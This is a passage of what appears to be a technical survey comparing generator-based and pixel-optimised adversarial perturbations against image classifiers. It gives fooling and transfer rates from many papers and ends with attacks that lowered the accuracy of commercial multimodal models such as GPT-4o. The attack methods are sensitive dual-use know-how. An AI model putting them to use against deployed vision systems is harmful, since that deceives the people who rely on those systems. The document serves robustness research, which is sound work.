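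Liu and colleagues learned their subspace by training an autoencoder to compress and rebuild gradients collected from a reference model on 9,000 images. During the attack, they decoded random codes into directions and tried those on the target model. On CUB-200, the existing HopSkipJump attack needed about 10,000 queries to reduce a classifier's accuracy from 100% to 66% with a Euclidean limit of 2. With the learned directions, it needed fewer than 1,000.

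The median perturbation at the end of the HopSkipJump attack fell from 2.64 to 0.82 on CUB-200, but only from 1.63 to 1.07 on ImageNet with a vision transformer and from 2.94 to 2.51 on a collection of car photographs. The images used to learn the subspace need not resemble the target's training data. In a separate test on CUB-200, learning the subspace from photographs of faces still gave a median of about 0.76, compared with 1.81 for the original attack.

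These savings don't require the perturbation to be a low-rank matrix. The directions come from a trained neural network, as in the latent-space attacks, and a full count of parameters should include its weights. When Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a linear method, and kept 9,024 components, the attack did about as well as the original. This is a weak test of linear subspaces because, if each of the 9,000 gradients counts as one vector, 9,024 components are enough to keep all of them without any selection.

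### Savings in time

An attacker with gradients gains much less from optimising fewer numbers, because one backward pass through the classifier gives the gradient for all 150,528 values at once. Savostianova and colleagues timed their attacks on batches of 100 ImageNet photographs. Against the undefended ResNet-50, the rank-22 attack took 728 milliseconds and the pixel attack took 717. Against a larger robust model, they took 9,964 and 9,941 milliseconds. Running the classifier takes almost all of the time, and multiplying the thin matrices adds a little.

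The low-rank attack is much faster than running the pixel attack and then reducing its output to rank 22, which took 3,167 milliseconds on the undefended model because of the extra matrix calculations. The two methods left almost the same share of labels unchanged, so an attacker who already has a pixel perturbation can compress it afterwards and still have an attack about as strong as the low-rank one.

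A restricted attack can save time if it needs fewer steps. Sharma and colleagues found that, against an adversarially trained classifier, a single-step attack restricted to low frequencies succeeded more often than an unrestricted one. After ten steps the unrestricted attack had caught up, except when the attack was targeted. Against the undefended classifier, the unrestricted attack was stronger.

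## Does a generator make stronger universal perturbations?

Generators do not make stronger universal perturbations in general. Early generators beat the first universal attack, but later pixel-optimised attacks have matched or beaten them while training far fewer parameters. The main controlled study still found that generated perturbations often transfer better, but its generator could adapt the perturbation to each image.

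### The first results

Poursaeed and colleagues compared their universal generator with the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set. Each attack added one fixed perturbation to every image. The table gives the fooling rates.

| Limit on the perturbation | Classifier | Generator | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean size 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
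| Euclidean size 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| Euclidean size 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| 10 per value | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| 10 per value | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| 10 per value | Inception | 82.7% | 78.9% |

The generator did better in five of the six rows, but on ResNet-152 it was nine points worse. In the Inception row, the generator attacked Inception-v3 and the original algorithm attacked Inception-v1 (GoogLeNet), so the two results are not directly comparable.

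The two attacks differ in their training as well as their parameters. The original algorithm works through the images one at a time, whereas generator training maximises an average loss over many images. The generator's gains could therefore come from better training rather than from its extra weights.

### The case for optimising pixels directly

Zhang and colleagues made this argument in their 2021 survey. They credit the generators' early success to standard techniques for training neural networks, and count the need for a separate network as a drawback. An attacker can apply the same techniques to the perturbation itself. The survey supports this with fooling rates from the original papers, for attacks that use ImageNet training images and have full access to the target model:

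| Attack | What it trains | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | pixels | 93.3% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| SV-UAP | pixels | – | – | 52.0% | 60.0% | – |
| Generative Adversarial Perturbations | generator | – | 82.7% | 83.7% | 80.1% | – |
| *NAG* | generator | 96.4% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| DF-UAP | pixels | 96.2% | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
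| Cos-UAP | pixels | 96.5% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% |

SV-UAP calculates its perturbation from the derivatives of one hidden layer of the classifier. DF-UAP optimises the pixels with Adam on minibatches, and Cos-UAP adds a loss based on the angle between the classifier's outputs before and after the attack. The largest gains over the generators are on the two VGG classifiers. On AlexNet and GoogLeNet, *NAG* is slightly ahead of DF-UAP and almost level with Cos-UAP. The survey lists the 82.7% under GoogLeNet, although Poursaeed and colleagues measured it on Inception-v3.

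Zhang and colleagues developed DF-UAP and Cos-UAP themselves, and the attacks in the table differ in loss, optimiser and training images. The table shows that an attacker can reach these fooling rates without a generator, but not that generators are inherently weaker.

Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020) had already built a stronger generator in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*. They kept the residual design and the noise input but changed the loss. They had noticed that different classifiers respond similarly to an image in their first layer but differently in later ones, so they added a term that increases activity in the first layer, hoping that the perturbation would transfer better.

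With a budget of 10, their generator fooled VGG-16 on 95.7% of images, VGG-19 on 94.0% and ResNet-152 on 90.4%, all within 1.5 points of DF-UAP's rates. With a Euclidean limit of 2,000, it reached 88.7% on ResNet-152, which closed the nine-point gap in the 2018 results.

Much of the improvement came from the loss function. On a separate set of training images, the generator averaged 84.7% with cross-entropy alone and 91.3% with the added term. For VGG-19 the rate rose from 71.9% to 93.8%, with no change in the number of weights.

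### Six losses in both frameworks

Weng and colleagues ran the two kinds of attack under common conditions in 2023. They trained each attack on 20,000 images for five passes, in batches of 20, with the Adam optimiser and a budget of 10. That gives 5,000 updates per attack. They repeated this with six losses:

- **Activation:** increase the activity in the classifier's convolutional layers.
- **Cosine:** turn the classifier's list of label scores away from its original direction.
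- **Margin:** push the original label's score below that of the best alternative.
- **Negative cross-entropy:** lower the probability of the original label.
- **Least likely label:** raise the probability of the label that the classifier considered least likely.
- **Relative cross-entropy:** apply cross-entropy to the change in the scores rather than to the scores themselves.

The white-box figures in the next table are averages over VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The transfer figures are averages over DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. All the figures come from training on ImageNet photographs.

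| Loss | White-box, pixels | White-box, generator | From ResNet-50, pixels | From ResNet-50, generator | From VGG-19, pixels | From VGG-19, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 90.0% | 92.2% | 35.1% | 73.7% | 45.3% | 47.3% |
| Cosine | 96.1% | 95.6% | 71.3% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 56.8% |
| Margin | 88.3% | 97.9% | 57.0% | 76.0% | 43.6% | 49.3% |
| Negative cross-entropy | 94.2% | 99.0% | 59.9% | 77.6% | 52.8% | 60.8% |
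| Least likely label | 87.9% | 87.8% | 57.3% | 70.5% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 94.2% | 98.5% | 61.5% | 74.1% | 50.7% | 60.1% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that optimising pixels and training a generator have no significant difference in fooling rate. The white-box results partly support this conclusion. The two methods performed almost equally with the cosine and least-likely losses, but the generator's fooling rate was almost ten points higher with the margin loss. With negative cross-entropy, the pixel-optimised perturbation failed on about 6% of images and the generator's failed on only 1%. The study gives one figure for each setting and doesn't report the variation between repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

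Generators clearly outperform direct optimisation with the margin loss but tie with it with the cosine loss. The best loss differs between the two frameworks, and when each uses its best loss, the generator leads by 99.0% to 96.1%.

### Transfer depends on the surrogate

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the generator's perturbations transferred better than pixel-optimised ones under every loss. With the best loss for each framework, the generator averaged 77.6% and pixel optimisation 71.3%. Most of this lead came from DenseNet-121, where the generator reached 83.8% and pixel optimisation 69.7%. On GoogLeNet, the two were about one percentage point apart.

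With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the pixel-optimised attack at its best averaged 64.1%, against 60.8% for the generator. These averages include VGG-16, which is so similar to VGG-19 that almost any attack transfers to it. Without VGG-16, the averages are 54.6% and 48.7%.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the choice of loss affected direct pixel optimisation more than generator training. Across losses, transfer ranged from 35.1% to 71.3% for pixels and from 70.5% to 77.6% for the generator. A generator may therefore be safer when the attacker does not know which loss to use.

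Changing the training photographs had little effect on most of the attacks. Weng and colleagues also trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and still tested on ImageNet. White-box averages changed by less than three points, except for the pixel-optimised attack with the margin loss, which fell from 88.3% to 77.5%.

### Targeted attacks and defended models

For targeted attacks, Weng and colleagues averaged results over eight chosen labels. With the margin loss, the pixel-optimised perturbation produced the chosen label on 78.1% of images in the white-box test, compared with 70.0% for the generator. The generator did better in transfer from ResNet-50, with 21.5% compared with 11.8% for the pixel-optimised perturbation. Neither attack transferred usefully from VGG-19, where every average was 2% or less.

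The generator's white-box deficit varied between models. With cross-entropy, it was slightly ahead on VGG-16, at 79.7% against 78.8%, but far behind on ResNet-50, at 54.7% against 73.2%. Too little training could explain this, since a generator has millions of weights to adjust in the same 5,000 updates. Weng and colleagues did not report how the results change with longer training.

They also tested the untargeted attacks on defended versions of ResNet-50. Against the strongest adversarial training under a per-pixel limit, no attack in either framework fooled the classifier on more than 14% of images. Against the mildest adversarial training, the generator did better with all six losses. With the margin loss, it fooled the classifier on 48.0% of images, compared with 19.2% when pixels were optimised directly. The generator also did better against classifiers trained only on stylised images,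 which discourage reliance on texture.

### The generator could see each image

Weng and colleagues' generator takes each image as input, so their results mix the effect of training weights with that of tailoring the perturbation to the image. Tailoring alone can raise success rates substantially. In Poursaeed and colleagues' targeted attacks, universal perturbations averaged 52.0% success over ten random labels, while perturbations tailored to each image averaged 89.1%. This 37-point gap exceeds any between the frameworks' white-box averages in Weng and colleagues' study.

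The generator's leads in untargeted attacks and in transfer could come from adapting the perturbation to each image, from the network, or from both. The pixel-optimised attack's lead in white-box targeted attacks is more convincing, because it succeeded more often despite using the same perturbation on every image. Weng and colleagues also used different learning rates, 0.005 for the pixels and 0.002 for the generator, which they took from earlier work.

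All the standard classifiers in the study are convolutional networks introduced between 2014 and 2016. Its findings may not apply to more recent architectures.

### Comparing one fixed perturbation with another

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) avoided this confound in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* by comparing only universal perturbations. They retrained Poursaeed and colleagues' generator and compared it with Shafahi and colleagues' minibatch pixel attack and with their own improvement on that attack.

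The improvement deals with a weakness of sign steps. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is 0.70 on one batch of images and −0.01 on the next. Together they strongly favour raising the value, but their signs are +1 and −1, so the two steps cancel. Liu and colleagues' method, stochastic gradient aggregation, delays taking the sign:

1. Take 250 training images and make a temporary copy of the perturbation.
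2. Draw a small batch from these images, compute the gradient at the copy and move the copy by a sign step.
3. Repeat this many times, adding up the gradients.
4. Discard the copy, and move the real perturbation one step in the direction given by the sign of the summed gradient.
5. Clip the perturbation to the budget and continue with the next 250 images.

The method needs more gradient calculations but still trains only one perturbation. Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra calculations explained the gain by running the same trial steps but keeping the copy itself as the new perturbation. This worked much worse than summing the gradients.

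The next table gives fooling rates for attacks using 10,000 training images and a budget of 10. Both pixel-optimised attacks use cross-entropy, and the transfer columns give the average fooling rate on the four classifiers other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | White-box: generator | White-box: plain pixels | White-box: aggregation | Transfer: generator | Transfer: plain pixels | Transfer: aggregation |
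|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.1% | 96.0% | 97.2% | 40.6% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.6% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 69.3% |
| VGG-16 | 82.2% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 42.6% | 54.2% | 60.7% |
| VGG-19 | 79.1% | 92.9% | 97.4% | 53.0% | 54.3% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.8% | 90.8% | 93.2% | 57.0% | 62.4% | 67.8% |

Even the plain pixel-optimised attack beat the generator for every surrogate, on both the white-box and transfer averages. However, this was the 2018 generator, and Hashemi and colleagues' version reached 90.4% on ResNet-152, compared with 67.8% for the one Liu and colleagues retrained.

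Hashemi and colleagues' generator is a better comparison for gradient aggregation because they used the same budget, number of training images and validation set. The two papers share nine combinations of surrogate and target. Aggregation did better in seven, including all three white-box cases. The generator did better in the other two, both transfers from ResNet-152, with 86.2% against 81.0% on VGG-16 and 82.4% against 78.3% on VGG-19.

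Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern, with generators transferring better from a ResNet and directly optimised pixels transferring better from a VGG. Hashemi and colleagues' generator does not take the image as input, so image input cannot be the only possible cause. Their first-layer loss might be a cause, because the aggregation attack did not use it.

By 2025, a pixel-optimised attack had overtaken the generator in these two cases as well. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) trains a perturbation without any photographs. The method adds the current perturbation to random noise, then crops and enlarges ten regions of the result to use as substitute images. This works because a partly trained perturbation already contains patterns that the classifier recognises as objects. The method also randomly rotates, rescales or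 shuffles the substitutes and gives more weight to those that the perturbation affects least. A perturbation trained against ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 88.6% of images and VGG-19 on 87.4%.

Lee and colleagues' attack is weaker on ResNet-152 itself, at 85.7%, so its advantage is in transfer. In a comparison of attacks that use no original training data, it averaged 90.0% in white-box tests on five classifiers, while a 2018 generator trained on images synthesised from the classifier averaged 73.9%. These attacks are seven years apart, so comparing them is a poor test of generators in general.

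Comparisons between papers need caution because two sets of results for the original universal algorithm differ by more than most methods differ from each other. Hashemi and colleagues quote a published transfer rate of 63.4% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, but Liu and colleagues' rerun reached 29.4%. From ResNet-152 to VGG-16, the published rate was 47.0% and the rerun reached 64.0%.

### Small training sets

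The evidence does not clearly show that a generator needs more training images than direct pixel optimisation, even though it has many more weights to fit. Weng and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with training sets of different sizes and found little change in either framework. Even 100 images were enough for a high fooling rate with negative cross-entropy, and for a targeted attack towards the label "grey owl".

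Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they cut the training set from 10,000 images to 500. The average white-box fooling rate over their five classifiers fell from 79% to 66% for the generator, from 93% to 63% for plain pixel optimisation and from 95% to 79% for gradient aggregation. Plain pixel optimisation therefore lost the most, and neither of the other two attacks trains fewer parameters.

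The number of updates may explain part of that loss. With batches of 250 images and 20 passes, 10,000 images give 800 updates and 500 images give only 40. If Liu and colleagues kept those settings, the plain attack had far fewer updates in which to improve. The loss varied widely between classifiers, with the attack's rate falling to 23% on ResNet-152 but staying at 92% on AlexNet.

### Strength and the number of trained parameters

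In the universal results, fooling rates do not rise steadily with the number of trained parameters. The next table lists white-box fooling rates and parameter counts for 224 by 224 images. The count for *NAG* comes from the unofficial code, and the count for Hashemi and colleagues' generator assumes the common six-block design.

| Attack | Trained parameters | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
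| Original algorithm | 150,528 | 78.3% | 84.0% |
| *NAG* | 11.3 million | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| DF-UAP | 150,528 | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| Noise-fed generator with first-layer loss | 7.8 million | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Gradient aggregation with momentum | 150,528 | 98.4% | 94.0% |

On VGG-16, the three pixel-optimised attacks differ by 20 points, although they train the same number of values. The two generators differ by 18 points, and the smaller one is stronger. The loss and the optimiser evidently matter more than the parameter count.

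Weng and colleagues' generator beat the pixel-optimised perturbation by 6.3 points in transfer from ResNet-50. If they used the six-block design, the generator required 52 times as many stored numbers.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Universal attacks developed for convolutional networks often work poorly on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to the others. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) also notes this limitation. When Lee and colleagues made their perturbation on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it fooled that model on 86.6% of images. A perturbation made on the transformer DeiT3 fooled DeiT3 on only 9.5%, although it fooled five older convolutional networks on an average of 43.1%. Their loss targets the activity of convolutional layers, which may explain the low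 rate on DeiT3.

Recent work on universal attacks also targets vision-language models, which relate images to text. For example, *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports universal perturbations for CLIP that transfer across data, domains, models and tasks.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) introduced ETU, which optimises pixels directly. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) introduced C-PGC, which trains generators, and reported that it transferred better than ETU in most tests. For example, with X-VLM as the surrogate model, the success rate against a transformer version of CLIP was 40.2% for C-PGC and 12.9% for ETU in one direction of image-text retrieval.

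But C-PGC also changes a word in the caption, while ETU changes only the image. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) shows how much the text can contribute. Its attack, HRA, optimises an image perturbation directly and separately selects a replacement word. The word replacement alone beat the complete C-PGC attack on five of six unseen models in text-to-image retrieval. Against the model ALBEF, it succeeded in 58.0% of cases, compared with 35.9% for C-PGC.

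Image captioning gives a fairer comparison because the model receives no caption that the attacker could alter. HRA's developers made perturbations with a budget of 12 on two surrogates, CLIP and ALBEF, and tested them on a third model, BLIP. All three used transformers to process images. The CIDEr scores below measure agreement with human-written captions, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

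| Attack | What it trains | Made on CLIP | Made on ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 131.4 | 131.4 |
| Gradient aggregation | pixels | 120.5 | 112.3 |
| C-PGC | generator | 117.3 | 112.7 |
| ETU | pixels | 114.8 | 109.3 |
| HRA | pixels | 106.6 | 108.2 |

ETU and HRA both beat the generator with either surrogate. HRA's advantage comes from its modified update rule, which combines the current gradient with the previous one and with gradients from a few trial steps ahead. The comparison includes no generator trained with HRA's loss and data augmentation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training weights instead of pixels. It does show that, without training a network, a universal attack on a transformer can transfer better than one from an existing generator.

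## Which transfers better to models the attacker has not seen?

Neither method transfers better in general. In a 2026 benchmark of untargeted attacks, the best generator transferred better than most per-image pixel-optimised attacks but worse than a few. In targeted attacks, generators had a large lead until researchers ran pixel-optimised attacks for hundreds of steps instead of about 20, which removed most of that lead.

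A per-image attack and a generator that takes the image as input can both tailor the perturbation to the image, so comparing them avoids the imbalance that affects many studies of universal perturbations.

### How a per-image attack overfits its surrogate

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares transfer with generalisation in machine learning, as does *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (2025). In this analogy, the perturbation's pixel values are the network's weights, the surrogate is the training data and the unseen models are the test data. An attack on a single surrogate therefore fits every pixel value to a training set of one model. When Niu and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with a basic momentum method, the attacks fooled that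 model on 99.8% of 1,000 photographs, but eight other models on an average of only 28.6%.

The momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum of gradients, g, and updates it at each step:

g ← μg + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

It then moves every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction given by the sign of g. Here μ sets how much earlier gradients count, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the new gradient. The running sum steadies the direction of the attack, but all the gradients come from the same model.

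Many later attacks average gradients from several points near the current image at each step. GRA does this and also reduces the changes to pixel values whose direction keeps switching. Niu and colleagues' method, GGS, takes 20 points per step and shifts each one by a random amount in the direction of the previous point's gradient. It fooled the eight unseen models on an average of 79.9% of images. Two variants that adjust the same pixel values did worse, averaging 63.7% with independent random points and 58.8% when each point was shifted along the sum of all the previous gradients.

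Other attacks transform the image before computing the gradient. The diverse inputs method randomly resizes and pads the image with a set probability. Gu and colleagues report that raising this probability improves transfer, with a much milder loss of strength on the surrogate. L2T (Learn to Transform) chooses a new combination of transformations at each step. OPS combines random transformations with random changes to the perturbed image.

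An attacker can also fine-tune the surrogate before the attack. DRA does this to bring the surrogate's gradients closer to the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. The attacker then optimises pixels on the fine-tuned model as usual.

### What transferable generators optimise

A generator has to learn patterns that work on many images, but it can still overfit the surrogate. Researchers have tried to prevent this mainly by changing the loss.

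Muzammal Naseer and others introduced the cross-domain attack, CDA, in 2019. It trains its generator with the relative cross-entropy that Weng and colleagues tested, a relativistic loss that depends on how much the perturbation changes the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives a photograph a score of 10 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". Its probability for "cat" is 99.75%, so the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the cat score has a size of 0.0025. At the start of the attack, neither score has changed, so the relativistic loss gives each label a probability of 50% and its gradient has a size of 0.5. Images that the classifier labels confidently therefore influence the generator's early training more than they would with ordinary cross-entropy. CDA can also train its generator on paintings or cartoons and then attack photographs.

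Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (LTP) followed in 2021. It doesn't use labels, and maximises the distance between the surrogate's internal features for the original and perturbed images. This feature separation doesn't specify which class the classifier should assign to the perturbed image, so it suits untargeted attacks.

For targeted attacks, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, introduced a method called TTP. They argue that the boundaries between labels differ from one model to another, so an attack should make the perturbed images resemble real images of the target class instead. Each training step works as follows:

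1. Take a batch of source photographs and a batch of photographs of the target class.
2. Make a second copy of each source photograph by randomly rotating, cropping, flipping or recolouring it.
3. Run the originals and the copies through the generator, smooth its outputs with a small filter and clip them to within the budget of their inputs.
4. Run these images and the target photographs through the frozen surrogate.
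5. Update the generator so that the surrogate's outputs for the two groups become more alike.

The main loss compares two lists of label probabilities, P′ for a perturbed image and Q for a photograph of the target class:

KL(P′‖Q) + KL(Q‖P′), where KL(P‖Q) = Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two lists are identical. Suppose the surrogate gives a real fire truck 80% for "fire truck" and 15% for "ambulance". Ordinary cross-entropy would push the first figure towards 100%, while TTP is trained to reproduce both. A further term makes the similarities between perturbed images and their transformed copies resemble those among the target photographs.

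Naseer and colleagues trained each TTP generator for 20 passes over 50,000 source images, with 1,300 images of its target class. TTP doesn't need class labels for the source images, and it worked with a surrogate model that had learned its features without labels.

M3D uses two surrogate models, called discriminators. According to Wang and colleagues, its theory links transfer to the attack's error on the surrogates and the largest disagreement between them. The generator is therefore trained to make both discriminators output the target label while reducing their disagreement. A perturbation that relies on one model's peculiarities should do badly on this objective.

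### Untargeted attacks in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested about a hundred attacks in February 2026, using 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255. They used eight standard classifiers, four convolutional and four based on transformers, and five defences. The defences were adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which adds random noise to the input), and three methods that clean the image before classifying it.

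The next table shows selected untargeted results. The published averages cover all 13 models, including ResNet-50, the usual surrogate. The last two columns separate the other standard models from the defences.

| Attack | What the attacker trains | All 13 models | Seven standard models without ResNet-50 | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | pixels | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| GRA | pixels | 67.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% |
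| CDA | generator | 69.6% | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| LTP | generator | 75.1% | 87.5% | 52.7% |
| MEF | pixels | 77.5% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| DRA | surrogate, then pixels | 86.4% | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| OPS | pixels | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

Only five pixel-optimised attacks averaged more than LTP: the three at the bottom of the table, L2T at 76.4%, and LL2S, which uses a transformer as its surrogate, at 75.6%. MEF looks for perturbations whose loss stays high at nearby points. LTP did slightly better than MEF on the standard models but worse against the defences. Among the standard models, LTP's weakest results were on the transformers ViT and PiT, at 53.5% and 69.7%.

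The success rates include mistakes that a model would make without any attack. This matters most for the adversarially trained model, which got 39.7% of images wrong under the basic iterative attack and 41.1% under LTP. Most of these errors are probably unrelated to the attacks. OPS raised the error rate to 60.9% and DRA to 70.8%, so these two attacks clearly affected the model.

The benchmark's generator tables also name neither the surrogate model nor the training images. The default surrogate is ResNet-50, and most tables for pixel-optimised attacks restate this. However, five of the seven attacks in the untargeted generator category fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, three of them by more than 17 percentage points. Attacks usually work best on their own surrogate, so some of the generators may have been trained against a different model.

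Leaving out ResNet-50 removes a white-box result from the pixel-optimised averages, but LTP's average might still include one. If LTP's surrogate was VGG-16, that model should be left out too, and LTP and MEF would then both average about 85% on the remaining six standard models. OPS would still lead LTP after this correction, but a fair comparison would need the same surrogate for both.

Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between categories may mislead, because an attacker can combine methods from several of them. For example, Niu and colleagues added GGS to the diverse inputs method and raised its average success from 51.3% to 90.1% on their nine models, including the surrogate. A generator can also use image transformations during training, as GE-AdvGAN does.

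The categories also don't separate attacks by whether they train a network. The generator category includes DiffAttack, which changes the internal codes of a diffusion model for each image. DRA counts as a model-related attack, even though it trains a network before optimising any pixels.

### The dispute over targeted transfer

Targeted transfer is harder because the unseen model must predict one particular wrong label. Naseer and colleagues reported a very large advantage for generators. The table shows success rates averaged over ten target labels, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16.

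| Attack | What the attacker trains | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | pixels | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Diverse inputs | pixels | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| Po+Trip | pixels | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues' generator | generator | 71.7% | 64.9% |
| CDA | generator | 73.6% | 70.3% |
| TTP | generator | 81.6% | 80.6% |

Po+Trip replaces cross-entropy with a loss that pulls the image towards the target label and away from the original one. Naseer and colleagues ran each competing attack with its developers' default settings. They concluded that generators were far better than attacks that optimise each image separately.

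In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued that researchers had been stopping targeted pixel-optimised attacks too early. These attacks typically ran for 20 steps or fewer, as untargeted ones did, but targeted transfer kept improving for much longer. A later version of the paper added a direct comparison with TTP.

Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 photographs, each with a specified target label, a budget of 16 and a step size of 2. Their attacks combined momentum, random resizing and a smoothed gradient. The next table gives their success rates on DenseNet-121 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

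| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

The logit loss is the negative of the classifier's raw score for the target label, before the scores become probabilities. It was slightly better than cross-entropy after 20 steps but 30 points better after 300. Stopping early can also reverse the ranking of two losses. In a test with several similar surrogates, Po+Trip scored 56.8% against 51.6% for cross-entropy after 20 steps, but 84.4% against 87.7% after 100.

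Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's advantage to its gradient. If pₜ is the probability of the target label, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target's score is pₜ − 1, which shrinks to −0.01 when pₜ reaches 99%. The gradient of the logit loss is always −1.

This can't be the whole explanation. The momentum method divides each gradient by its total size and uses only the sign of the running sum, so shrinking every entry in a gradient by the same factor has no effect apart from rounding. The two losses' gradients also point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the target's score and lowers the scores of the strongest competing classes on the surrogate, while the logit loss only raises the target's score. If those classes vary between models, the logit loss's direction may transfer better.

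For the comparison with TTP, Zhao and colleagues ran the ten-target test that TTP's developers had used, but on their own set of 1,000 photographs. The table gives the results for a single ResNet-50 surrogate and for four ResNets together.

| Budget | Surrogate | Tested on | TTP | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| 16 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% |
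| 16 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| 16 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| 8 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 37.5% | 44.5% |
| 8 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| 8 | Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| 8 | Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 66.2% | 87.0% |

With one surrogate and a budget of 16, TTP led the logit attack by four to six points. TTP's own paper had reported larger leads on DenseNet-121, of 62 points over Po+Trip and, in a smaller test, 36 over FDA, a pixel-optimised attack that also trains small extra classifiers for each target label. With four surrogates, the logit attack won every comparison. It also did better at the smaller budget, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because TTP relies on visible patterns from the target class, which need larger perturbations to appear. If they used generators trained at a budget of 16 and only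 tightened the limit, that mismatch would explain part of TTP's weaker result.

The reply is less convincing for weaker surrogates, because all these tests used ResNets. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, the logit attack with VGG-16 as the surrogate succeeded against DenseNet-121 on only 13.2% of images. TTP, with VGG-19 as the surrogate, succeeded on 45.8% against the same model. The surrogates and target labels differed, but the labels probably explain little of the gap. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, switching to the ten-target test raised the logit attack's success on DenseNet-121 by only about three percentage points.

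The choice of target can matter much more when it depends on the image. Zhao and colleagues tried target labels at different ranks in the classifier's predictions for each original image. The logit attack succeeded in 83.8% of cases when the target was the second most likely label and 52.8% when it was the least likely of 1,000. The cross-entropy attack succeeded in 89.9% and 25.1%, so testing only easy targets would have made cross-entropy look like the better loss.

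Even the stronger attack transferred poorly to a commercial service. Zhao and colleagues attacked four different surrogates together and submitted 100 images to Google Cloud Vision. The service's answers included the target label, or a close equivalent, for 18 images with the logit loss and seven with cross-entropy. They didn't test TTP on this service.

### Later pixel-optimised and generator attacks

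Later pixel-optimised methods improved targeted transfer further without training a generator. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) optimises the perturbation on both the whole image and a random crop, while making the surrogate's features for the two more similar. It reports an average gain of 6% over ODI, an earlier method that feeds the surrogate images of random three-dimensional objects with the perturbed image pasted onto them. The gain was smaller when the method was combined with the logit loss, because that loss can grow without limit and comes to dominate the bounded similarity term.

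*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes a finished perturbation using the surrogate's internal features and averages the intermediate results. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, this raised the success rate of the cross-entropy attack on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%. The logit attack gained about ten percentage points when transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Weak losses gained most, so some of the difference between losses in earlier studies came from how the attack finished.

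Some recent studies still run targeted attacks for very few steps. Niu and colleagues updated the perturbation only ten times, with 20 gradients per update for GGS. Using perturbations made on ResNet-50, GGS succeeded on 28.6% of images against DenseNet-121 and averaged 8.5% over all eight unseen models. The published average of 17.7% is higher because it includes 90.7% on ResNet-50 itself. GGS did well compared with the other methods in the study, but the logit attack had reached 72.5% on DenseNet-121 years earlier, using 300 updates with one gradient each.

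Niu and colleagues also tested untargeted perturbations from three surrogates on five commercial models that accept images and text, including GPT-4o and versions of Gemini and Claude. The models' average accuracy was 79.2% on clean images, 74.7% under the basic momentum attack and 47.5% under GGS. The experiment did not include a generator, and newer models have since replaced these five.

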